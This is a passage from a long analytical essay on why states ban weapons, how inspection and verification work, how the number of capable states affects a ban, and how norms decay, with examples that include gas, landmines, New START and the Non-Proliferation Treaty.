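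They also agree with Devereaux that so many European states gave up mines because their governments felt safe in the 1990s and expected to fight any major war beside the Americans, who had kept theirs. The United States had to plan for a North Korean invasion. Under President Obama, its commanders in Korea were still lobbying to keep mines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Land mines are back*. Finland fits this explanation less well. It has a long border with Russia and was outside NATO at the time, but it joined the treaty in 2012, after years of hesitation.

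### Does a ban make a weapon useless?

Price and Tannenwald reply to skeptics that armies were unready to use gas partly because of the norm against it. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines may have reduced the military value of those weapons in the same way. Tollefsen and Evans report that few production lines for the mines remain and that the designs have hardly changed since the 1980s. They take the lack of innovation as a sign of declining military value, but a treaty that forbids most of the world's states to make mines would also discourage innovation. Both causes probably contributed, since the designs stopped improving about a decade before the treaty.

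For gas, the argument fits 1939 better than the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades developing and stockpiling nerve agents, so lack of effort can't explain why they struggled to find a role for them.

States sometimes give up weapons that their own soldiers value. Prime Minister Gordon Brown committed Britain to the ban on cluster munitions in 2008 despite intense opposition from its armed forces, according to Verdirame and colleagues. A skeptic can reply that Britain did not lose the weapon entirely, because the treaty allows members to fight alongside allies that use it.

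A weapon's value also depends on the opponent. Engelsberg Ideas' *Chemical weapons and war* argues that Assad was close to defeat in August 2013 and that the sarin attack near Damascus stopped the rebels' advance. The same attack would have done little harm to troops in masks and suits. Devereaux accepts this, but it makes his explanation hard to separate from fear of retaliation. An enemy without gas usually has little protection against it either, so both explanations predict attacks on much the same victims.

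### Does breaking the rules help a state win?

Skeptics assume that states break rules when doing so helps them. Belanger (2014), in *Fear, Hope, and War*, tested whether it does, using Morrow and Jo's data on 48 wars between states from 1899 to 1991. For each of nine issues, Morrow and Jo rate the seriousness of a state's violations from 1 to 4 and their frequency from 1 to 4. Belanger combines the ratings:

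**violation score = (seriousness × frequency)²**

A state with no violations scores 1 and the worst offender scores 256. Squaring gives the most weight to differences among the worst offenders. Going from no violations to occasional minor ones adds 15 points, while going from common to massive violations of the most serious kind adds 112. Belanger then compares each state's record with its enemy's and estimates how the difference relates to the war's outcome, controlling for 14 other factors such as population, democracy and who attacked first.

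States that behaved better than their enemies tended to do better in the war. In Belanger's main model, a state's chance of winning or drawing was 12 to 18 percentage points higher when its record relative to its enemy's improved by the equivalent of going from many frequent major violations to some occasional ones on a single issue. In eight of twelve estimates for chemical and biological weapons, the state with the better record did better, and the other four showed no clear effect. The exception was armistices, where states with better records than their enemies did worse.

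Belanger argues that restraint gives the other side a reason to stop fighting. Soldiers who expect decent treatment are more willing to surrender, and neutral countries are less likely to join the enemy.

The relationship could also run the other way, if states commit atrocities because they are losing. Belanger checked this by comparing the date of each first violation with the point after which one side won every remaining battle. About 77 percent of first violations came before that point. Morrow's *Order within Anarchy* also finds that violations come early in wars. These findings make reverse causation less likely but don't rule it out, because a government may expect from the first day that a war will be desperate.

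There are other reasons for caution. The two world wars supply 41 percent of the data and 52 of the 77 worst violations, and when they are excluded, a state's own conduct has no significant effect. Belanger selected the 14 controls from more than 56 candidates. In one of the older models Belanger borrowed, compliance had little significance until Belanger changed the statistical method and added controls. The result for chemical and biological weapons is especially fragile, because only eight entries record massive violations, and the category also includes large nuclear attacks and some incendiaries.

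The study gives some reason to doubt that violators usually gain what they hope for, as Germany did not in 1915, though it doesn't show that using gas loses wars. If violators often misjudge the benefits, an explanation based on usefulness has to be about what commanders believe about a weapon, and those beliefs come partly from their training and from the norm itself.

### How much does usefulness explain?

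Usefulness alone explains fairly well which weapons states agree to stop owning. The major powers gave up gas and blinding lasers, while most of them kept mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Most states that joined the mine treaty either did not expect to fight a large land war or expected American help if they had to.

The view that states give up only weapons they do not need is a poorer explanation of what they do with the weapons they keep. The United States has kept nuclear weapons because it considers them useful, but it did not use them in Korea or Vietnam, where some officials thought they would help. Morrow found that states complied better with the rules on gas than with those on the treatment of civilians. A skeptic can explain this by saying that commanders thought bombing cities useful and gas much less so. But usefulness does not explain why many armies have killed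 prisoners, since an army gains little by doing so.

Usefulness also does not explain why other governments react so strongly to gas. Armies abandoned airship bombers without any stigma attaching to them. The United States threatened air strikes over gas in Syria, but no government would do the same over the return of airship bombers.

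## Why do some bans need inspection, and why do states refuse it?

A government that could manage without a weapon may still keep it if it cannot tell whether its rival has given up the same weapon. Inspectors could find out and would cost far less than an arms race, but governments have often refused to let them in.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse inspection because inspectors see more than the forbidden weapon. An inspector who checks that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn what else is there and how to attack it. Inspection close enough to catch cheating may therefore expose the inspected state to attack, a problem they call the transparency-security trade-off.

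### When spying is enough

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states divide something they both want, and only one of them, the builder, could build a new weapon. In each round the other state, the watcher, proposes a division. If the builder accepts, it then decides whether to work on the weapon in secret. If the work succeeds, the watcher knows at once and has to offer more from then on. If it fails, the watcher may or may not notice the attempt.

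Without an agreement the builder arms, and the watcher puts up with it, arms in response or attacks. All of these are wasteful, so both states could gain from a deal in which the watcher offers a more generous division for as long as it finds no sign of arming. If the watcher relies only on its own spies and satellites, such a deal is possible when:

**d[q + t(1 − q)]S ≥ −k + dqG**

Here d is the weight on the next round, written δ in the earlier formulas. The chance that a round of secret work succeeds is q, and the chance that the watcher catches a failed attempt is t. Each round of work costs k. G is how much better off the builder would be with the weapon than under the punishment for cheating. S is the surplus from the deal, meaning everything the two states would waste without it.

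The right side is what the builder expects to gain by cheating. The left side is the most it can expect to lose. The watcher withdraws the builder's reward if the work succeeds, or if it fails and the watcher finds out, and the reward can't be larger than S because the watcher would then prefer no deal.

Suppose d = 0.95, q = 0.1, k = 0.1, S = 2 and G = 6. If the thing in dispute is worth 1 per round, it is worth 20 over an endless future, so S = 2 means that rivalry would waste a tenth of its value. The right side is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.47. The left side is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9t) × 2, or 0.19 + 1.71t. The watcher must therefore catch at least about 16 percent of failed attempts, which a decent intelligence service might manage. If S is only 0.5, the left side falls to 0.0475 + 0.4275t, and the watcher must catch about 99 percent.

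With S back at 2, the required t would rise from 16 to 43 percent if the builder were skilled enough to double its chance of success to 0.2. Halving G to 3 would make spying unnecessary. This is why a cap on a weapon is easier to verify than a complete ban. A few hidden nuclear warheads add little if each side openly keeps a hundred, but they could decide a crisis if the other side has none.

### What inspectors might give away

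When spying is not enough, the builder can raise t by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned nothing of military value, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting the weapon. This result depends on their assumption that rounds are short enough for the watcher to react before the builder gets far. With S at 0.49 in the example above, a deal would fail even if t were 100 percent, because the builder might finish the weapon in the round it started.

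Inspectors do learn things, so a deal that includes them has to meet two conditions. The first is the same as before with a higher t. S and G may also change, because a watcher that catches the builder cheating can now use what its inspectors saw when it attacks. The second condition is:

**1 + dA − k + d[qN + (1 − q)V] ≤ 1/(1 − d)**

A is what the watcher could expect from a war or an arms race after inspecting the builder. N is what the builder could expect with the weapon, and V is what it could expect without the weapon once the deal had collapsed. The left side adds what the watcher could get by exploiting the inspections to what the builder could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. If the total exceeds the value of everything in dispute, no division can keep both states in the deal.

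In the first example, inspections could improve the watcher's prospects by about 1.5, out of a total of 20, before this condition failed. With S = 0.5, the limit is only about 0.005. So when competition would waste little, a deal needs nearly perfect detection, but the inspections that might provide it would undermine the deal if they improved the watcher's prospects by more than a tiny amount.

More thorough inspection gives other states better evidence that the builder is complying, but it also exposes more of the builder's defenses. If each extra visit reveals a lot about those defenses, inspection will endanger the builder before it convinces the other states, and no level of inspection will support a deal.

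How quickly inspection exposes a state's other military secrets depends partly on the weapon. The plants that make uranium or plutonium for bombs are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. Turning that material into a bomb is a smaller job. Many military bases could do it quickly and pass it off as ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to all of them. The risk of exposure also depends on the country. Inspections reveal less about a state whose press already reports on its armed forces than about one that keeps most things secret.

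### Iraq after 1991

Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear program from American intelligence before the 1991 Gulf War, and it concealed most of its biological program for years afterwards. Outsiders learned about some of this only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Spying was not enough to be sure that Iraq had disarmed, so inspectors needed to search the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that had concealed the programs.

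But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office was responsible for his safety. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected to his security. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

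This is good evidence that the trade-off shaped Iraq's behavior, but weaker evidence for Coe and Vaynman's further claim that without it the two countries would have avoided war. An American government that wanted Saddam gone for other reasons might have invaded whatever the inspectors reported.

### Why the interwar powers limited only warships

The Washington conference of 1921–22 produced the clause against gas, but it was more successful with battleships. Its naval treaty and the London treaty of 1930 limited the size, guns and total tonnage of large warships, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. Neither treaty provided for inspection. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear of one "from one source or another". Spies could not detect a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty did not think a small excess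 mattered.

Air and land forces were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspectors could have dealt with both problems. Allied inspectors had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919, and Britain and France thought the supervision had worked.

France insisted on inspection in any wider agreement, but Britain refused it. Britain's military stocks had fallen dangerously low, and inspectors would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise if it saw how low the stocks were. The United States worried that inspection would teach Japan too much about American defenses in the Philippines. This worry fits the model better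 than Britain's, which was largely about losing an ally's confidence.

In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman find little evidence in the conference records for a rival explanation, that the powers tried to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone. Each state tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive. Coe and Vaynman also point out that the powers could have made cheating on land easier to spot by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but at great cost to their economies.

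### The Cold War talks

In 1951 the CIA estimated that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but disclose more American secrets. In 1964 the United States proposed that both sides freeze their missile forces and admit inspectors. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could have accepted the inspections either.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers without on-site inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which could detect silos and submarines but not the missiles inside them, so negotiators limited what satellites could count. But the earlier proposed freeze would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, and by 1972 the two were roughly equal. Coe and Vaynman's comparison therefore can't fully separate the effect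 of better satellites from the effect of more equal arsenals.

The talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s are a better test, because the weapon stayed much the same while the inspection plan changed. These missiles traveled on mobile launchers that could move at night, out of sight of satellites. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. American officials then realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same right, and someone nicknamed the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the inspectors into a breakfast cereal plant.

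The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 relied on a less intrusive form of inspection. One Soviet factory made both a banned missile and a permitted one with an identical first stage, so American engineers designed a scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage without anyone opening the canister. It could identify the banned missile while revealing little about the permitted one.

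Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what they needed to hide. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganized the Soviet divisions were. The politicians outvoted him. They had come to think the generals were hiding incompetence, and that exposing it would be embarrassing but would not help the Americans much in a war.

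The severity of the trade-off therefore depends partly on what leaders believe, a point Egel and Vaynman (2021) emphasize in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*. That makes a deal possible where one had seemed hopeless, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because a scholar could call the trade-off severe whenever talks fail and mild whenever they succeed. Private documents help prevent this. Public positions are less reliable, because Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted, expecting Moscow to refuse and lose the moral high ground.

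Egel and Vaynman also note that detected cheating often goes unpunished. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated a 1972 treaty on missile defenses, but the treaty survived, and the United States signed the 1987 missile treaty before the two sides had settled the dispute. In the formula, a watcher that punishes only half of the attempts to cheat that it catches has to catch twice as many.

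### Telling military and civilian uses apart

Almost every weapon technology has some civilian use, so dual use alone can't explain why states managed to limit battleships but not bombers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, look at two features of a technology. One is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring a ban needs. The other is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy, which determines how much else inspectors would learn. They examined 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases:

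| | Embedded in few activities | Embedded in many activities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases: long-range rockets since 1970 and early space technology. States reached agreements with few obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Agreements relied on spying or on tightly restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States reached some agreements, often with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. The only agreement, on biological weapons, has no working verification. |

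Nuclear technology shows why the second feature matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a ban on nuclear weapons needs inspectors on site. But those inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials discussed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, they worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they mentioned no military risk beyond the nuclear program.

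Space technology became harder to control over time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In the 1978 talks on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators therefore wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that no one could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about American satellites.

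Vaynman and Volpe also explain SALT I differently, by pointing to the growing difference between Soviet missiles and space rockets. American satellites had found the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, but space rockets and military missiles then used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. This seems to usefully correct the satellite explanation more than replace it, since the United States still had to see the silos.

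Vaynman and Volpe call the box at the bottom right the "dead zone". It fits the record well, but the way they sort technologies is open to question. They describe both chemical and biological weapons as specialized products of very widespread industries, yet they put modern biotechnology in the dead zone and chemistry among the technologies with few uses, because its military role is narrow. If chemistry were in the dead zone too, the inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention would be a serious exception. They also expect artificial intelligence to belong in the dead zone, which would be an obstacle for proposals to verify AI agreements.

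### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union helped sponsor it and then secretly expanded its own program, largely in institutes disguised as civilian ones. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and foreigners could not go and check. Western governments learned how large the program was from scientists who began defecting in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

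In the model, t was very low, because equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. The punishment was weak too. A state could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The United States had given up its own germ weapons in 1969, so it had none left to threaten with.

American leaders accepted an unverified ban on germ weapons because they didn't expect to lose much if others cheated. They thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Soviet leaders evidently valued them more. An unverified ban can therefore appeal to a state that doesn't want the weapon while doing very little to stop one that does.

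The discovery did not lead to inspections. Coe and Vaynman quote the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who write that in 1991 the United States passed up the chance of routine inspections in Russia, mainly to protect its own biodefense program. The American government knew that the other side had cheated on an enormous scale, but it still preferred an unverified ban to letting foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

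### The end of New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, had the verification that the biological convention lacked. It took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to *After New START* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports eighteen inspection visits a year before the COVID-19 pandemic.

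The two governments agreed to stop inspections in 2020. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Russia refused to restart them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin also complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian strategic sites after helping Ukraine attack bomber bases. If he meant it, the war had made inspection more dangerous for Russia, as the model predicts.

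Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits anyway, and American officials reported that it stayed below them until the treaty ended. Without inspectors, they could count silos and bombers much more confidently than the warheads on each missile. The Russian International Affairs Council described the remaining arrangement as a good-faith commitment.

The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that it had a ten-year term and allowed one five-year extension, which the two presidents had used in 2021. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year. President Donald Trump turned the offer down and let the treaty lapse without trying to negotiate a successor, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

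Fear of inspectors can't explain that refusal, because the Russian offer did not involve any. Washington wanted a new agreement that included China. But China has little reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000 (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). At the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, the three leaders agreed only to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference had ended without a consensus six months earlier. Coe and Vaynman's model has only two states, so it doesn't cover how a third state's arming affects an agreement.

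### Why use bans need less inspection

A use ban avoids most of these difficulties, since victims can usually report an attack, so the Geneva Protocol needed no inspectors in chemical plants. Vaynman and Volpe think states should concentrate on restricting behavior when a technology is in the dead zone.

A use ban also reduces the reward for secret arming. Both sides may lawfully keep the weapon, so a hidden stock gives little advantage over a rival that also has the weapon. Under a possession ban, a rival that complies cannot retaliate in kind, so a state gains more by cheating. This raises G and the amount of monitoring the ban needs.

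Even a ban on use may need investigators after an attack, as the disputed reports from Ukraine show. A germ attack might look like a natural outbreak. Vaynman and Volpe admit that under a ban on use, other states can respond only after the damage is done, and a weapon that wins a war in a single strike may leave nobody able to respond.

A ban on use also leaves the weapons in existence, and they can cause harm even if no one uses them, as the American mustard bombs at Bari did.

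## How does the number of states able to build a weapon affect a ban?

The last of the six accounts holds that a ban weakens as the number of capable actors grows. These are states or organizations that could build the forbidden thing if they chose to. Coe and Vaynman's model of inspection has only two states, one that might arm and another that watches it. Most prohibitions have to hold among far more states, and the number able to break them usually grows as a technology gets older and cheaper, which is happening especially fast with the price of AI.

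### Why larger groups find it harder

The economist Mancur Olson's classic *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that self-interested people will not act for their common interest "unless the number of individuals in a group is quite small" or something forces or rewards them (quoted by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom). The argument applies to weapons bans because stopping the spread of a weapon benefits nearly every state, including those that did nothing to help, so each would like the others to impose the sanctions and make the threats.

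Suppose the burden of stopping a violator, in lost trade and military risk, is 10 units. A great power that would gain 12 from stopping it will bear the whole burden. If two powers would gain 7 each, neither will act alone, but they can share the burden. If a hundred states would gain 0.5 each, the total gain is 50, five times the burden, but no state has a reason to act. Olson called these three kinds of group privileged, intermediate and latent, according to the reading notes on Wikisum.

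*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) applies the argument to governments. Negotiation gets more complicated as more governments take part, because each has to work out what all the others want and will do. The two governments in the Cuban missile crisis managed this, but the larger group in the crisis of 1914 did not. A larger group is also more likely to include a government that is too impatient to care about later punishment, too weak at home to carry out a steady policy, or irrational.

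As more states become able to build a weapon, it also becomes harder to punish only the one that breaks the ban. In a prisoner's dilemma with two players, retaliation hurts only the cheat, but in one with twenty, a player who retaliates by breaking the rule also hurts the eighteen who kept it, and they may start breaking it too. This is a bigger problem for bans on possession than for bans on use. An army that answers gas with gas can direct it at the attacker, but a state that builds a nuclear bomb because its neighbor has one alarms its other neighbors too.

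In the concluding essay of the collection Oye introduced, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane write that reciprocity in a large group requires states to identify the violator, direct the punishment at it, and have enough long-term interest in the rule to carry the punishment out. If only two states can make a nerve agent, the victim of a secret attack knows whom to suspect, but if fifty can, it may never find out who was responsible. Even when the attacker is known, each government may wait for another to punish it.

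Institutions can help with some of this. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept an agreed list of goods that none of them would sell to the Soviet Union. The list defined what counted as cheating, so the allies didn't have to quarrel over every sale. But Oye points out that an embargo can fail if a single supplier sells the critical technology.

### When a few states can carry a rule

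Olson's argument is consistent with large groups in which a few members do the work. Enforcement depends on how many states must cooperate to make it worthwhile, and that number can stay small as the membership grows. Most members of a weapons treaty may contribute nothing beyond their own compliance.

The sociologist Pamela Oliver doubts that large groups are at a disadvantage at all, since they have more resources and more members who might contribute them. A treaty with 190 members is more likely than one with ten to include a government that cares enough to act. Three members of the Chemical Weapons Convention were enough to carry out the 2018 strikes on Syria.

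When more states can build a weapon, they are more likely to include both a stubborn violator of the ban and a determined enforcer. The effect on the ban depends largely on how much harm the violator can do before the enforcer stops it.

### How long would a ban survive?

Suppose each capable state has a 0.2 percent chance of breaking a ban in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that *n* states all keep it for *T* years is:

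**(1 − 0.002)^(n × T)**

For five states over fifty years, this chance is 0.998 to the power of 250, or about 61 percent. For fifty states over the same period, it is 0.998 to the power of 2,500, or about 0.7 percent.

| Capable states | Chance of no breach in 50 years | Average number of breaches in 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 61% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 14% | 2 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 5 |

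If ten times as many states can build the weapon, each state's annual risk of breaking the ban must be a tenth as large to keep the ban equally safe. With fifty states, each state's risk would have to be 0.02 percent a year to match the 61 percent.

In the middle column, the ban ends at the first breach. The last column is less gloomy, since fifty states would together break the ban about once a decade. A ban that can recover from a breach might last indefinitely at that rate.

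The assumption of independence is false, though, and it can make the estimated risk too high or too low. Governments often break a rule for a common reason, such as a world war. In the extreme case where each state's entire 0.2 percent annual risk came from a war in which every state broke the ban at once, the chance of fifty years without a breach would be 90 percent, however many states could build the weapon.

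One breach can also lead to others. If a violation raised every other state's risk to 2 percent in the following year, the chance of a second violation that year would be about 8 percent with four other states and about 63 percent with forty-nine. Kaplow (2014) looked for this effect in violations of the nuclear nonproliferation rules and found strong evidence that a regime's track record affects whether its members comply. Shared rivalries could produce some of the same pattern, because a regional conflict may give several governments a reason to cheat.

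The threat of punishment lowers the risk that a state will cheat. Suppose the five strongest of the fifty states keep their yearly risk of 0.2 percent, but their threats cut everyone else's to 0.02 percent. The ban's chance of lasting fifty years without a breach rises from 0.7 to 39 percent. But enforcement is seldom that even. Kaplow (2015) argues that enforcing states choose whom to punish partly by using a violator's other treaty memberships to judge whether punishment is likely to change its behavior.

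### Many states could make gas

Chemical weapons are the best case against a simple rule that bans weaken as more states become able to build the weapon. Any country with a modern chemical industry could make some, and a Japanese cult produced sarin in 1995. Yet since the Geneva Protocol came into force in 1928, only about five governments are well documented as having used lethal gas on a large scale in war: Italy, Japan, Egypt, Iraq and Syria. France's use of a toxic tear-gas mixture in Algerian caves is a borderline case.

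If fifty states could have made gas throughout that time, which is only a guess, five users in almost a century is roughly 0.1 percent per state per year, about half the figure in the example. So the calculation is about right that a ban among so many states will be broken, but it doesn't show whether the ban will then collapse. The ban on gas survived being broken. Italy's attacks in Ethiopia did not lead to gas warfare in Europe four years later, and most states with a chemical industry have never used gas.

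Having more states able to make chemical weapons may even have helped the ban on them. Armies have mostly gassed people who could not retaliate in kind, and the spread of chemical industry left fewer targets who couldn't. Kenneth Waltz made a similar argument about nuclear weapons, which he thought made states cautious. Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, quote him as saying that "more may be better".

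The difficulty with Waltz's argument is that deterrence has to work between every pair of rivals. Five nuclear states make 10 pairs and nine make 36. Many of these pairs, such as Britain and France, have nothing to fight about, but each new nuclear state still adds some risk that deterrence will fail. The spread of a weapon can thus temporarily strengthen the ban on its use even as it defeats any ban on possession.

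### How the superpowers limited the bomb

Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than many people expected in the 1950s. This is partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are expensive to make and hard to hide. But dozens of states have had the money and engineers to try to build one.

Scholars used to explain the Non-Proliferation Treaty either as a cartel, in which the superpowers forced an unequal rule on everyone else, or as a grand bargain, in which most states gave up the bomb in return for help with nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that each explanation needs the other. Most states would rather go without the bomb if their neighbors do too, so they comply voluntarily. A few want it regardless, and the superpowers have to coerce them, which is possible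 only because these states are so few.

The United States and the Soviet Union also had to trust each other. If the United States stopped its allies from building bombs while the Soviet Union armed its own, the United States would be worse off. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect enforcement to work only when both superpowers take part. They call this collusion because the two reached their understanding in private and sometimes disguised it. Collusion reduces a problem among more than a hundred states to one between two, where reciprocity works much better.

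Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s but saw advantages in letting some of their clients have nuclear weapons. In their view, both superpowers changed their minds after France and China became nuclear powers and more troublesome allies. They support this with records of the treaty negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply.

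The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald, is not convinced about the cause. He thinks that the superpowers reached agreement because each could now destroy the other, and that Moscow's main worry was West Germany. One Soviet diplomat said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious tension, while a West German one would risk a third world war. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, after West Germany had signed, the Soviet Union did not criticize it.

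The United States made exceptions too. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan it needed Pakistan's help, and Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, said it would set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear program "for the time being". According to Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, when the United States failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from developing nuclear weapons, it pressed them not to test their bombs or announce them. They see this as a way of limiting proliferation, since an open test might have provoked other states to follow. Nuti sees it as evidence that the Cold War took priority over nonproliferation. Both interpretations can be right, because a government that hides a breach for its own convenience also makes other states less likely to follow.

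Another explanation is competition among the companies and governments that sell nuclear technology. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that a buyer can play these suppliers off against one another until one offers sensitive equipment on easy terms. Great powers can restrain this competition, most easily when there is only one of them and least easily when there are several. The record roughly fits this argument. By Gheorghe's count, seven states acquired the bomb between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014, while South Africa gave its weapons up.

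Three periods and ten bombs are too few for a strong test. The countries with the strongest motives and the best laboratories would probably have succeeded first in any case, which would also make the numbers fall over time.

If Coe, Vaynman and Gheorghe are right, the number of enforcers and the relations between them matter more than the number of states that could build a bomb. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) think American pressure has already become less effective as the balance of power shifts and American politics grows more polarized. In 2026 the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warned that competition with Russia and China is eroding the cooperation that the nonproliferation system was built on. Three great powers can still collude, but each now has to worry that either of the other two might cheat.

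### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty make a difference?

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* reports that only North Korea withdrew from the treaty in its first fifty years. That is a low number for a treaty that lets members leave, but it could be just as low if most members had never wanted the bomb.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why the treaty's effect is hard to establish. Some governments joined because they had no interest in nuclear weapons. Others wanted them but joined reluctantly, under pressure or to get nuclear technology, and were then hindered by inspectors and the threat of sanctions. In others, a new leader regretted a predecessor's decision to sign. The treaty restrained only the governments that would otherwise have tried to build a bomb, and these are hard to identify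 because every government has a reason to claim that it never wanted one.

By 2016, thirteen statistical studies had tested whether membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was linked to less proliferation. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for the possibility that countries join because they already have little interest in nuclear weapons. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then matched members with non-members that had a similar likelihood. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for non-members, nearly six times as high.

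Matching can correct only for differences that researchers can measure, and a government would hide a wish for the bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculate that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. There have also been few nuclear programs, and historians disagree about when some began and ended, so small changes in the data can alter the findings.

The treaty likely reduced proliferation, though probably by less than a factor of six. The statistics also can't separate the treaty's effect from that of the superpowers' pressure. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, the two were parts of one system, and a treaty without enforcers would have had much less effect on the few states that most wanted the bomb.

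### When is one breach enough?

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, but that violation did not end the ban on possession. South Korea and Japan could both build a bomb fairly quickly, yet neither did, largely because an American alliance already protected them. Other governments contained the breach, as they had contained breaches of the ban on gas. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) observes that a treaty designed around five nuclear powers has trouble accommodating nine, but nine is still far fewer than the number of states that could have built the bomb.

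A ban is not in much more danger when fifty states can build the weapon than when five can, as long as other states can contain a violation. This is possible when the violation does limited harm and leaves them time to respond. They can condemn it, punish it or protect the violator's neighbors, and if the ban has many members, it may be easier to find a state willing to act.

The number of capable states matters far more when a single breach defeats the purpose of a prohibition. An embargo fails once one supplier sells the critical part, and a ban on developing a contagious germ weapon may fail for everyone if one laboratory makes the germ and lets it escape. Condemning the violator afterwards does not restore what the ban was meant to protect. For fifty capable states to have a 95 percent chance of avoiding any such breach for fifty years, each state's annual risk of a breach would have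 to be about 0.002 percent, a hundredth of the figure in the example.

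## How do prohibitions weaken, and do they ever die?

A ban can survive a violation that other states are willing to contain. It is more at risk if those states stop caring or if its members leave. Fazal and Gunitsky observe in *How Norms Die* that scholars have mostly studied how norms arise and spread. But theories of decay now exist, and the departure of five European countries from the mine treaty in 2025 and 2026 is a hard test of them.

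### Theories of decay

Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, argue that challengers are more likely to overturn a norm if they are stronger than its defenders. When they are stronger, the outcome depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its surroundings are. A vague norm in stable surroundings usually survives with a narrower scope, because governments can reinterpret it. A precise norm leaves little room for reinterpretation, so it dies if its surroundings change. In earlier work, Panke and Petersohn counted the rule against unrestricted submarine warfare among the dead or dying norms. The London Protocol stated that rule so precisely that governments could not reinterpret it to fit total war at sea.

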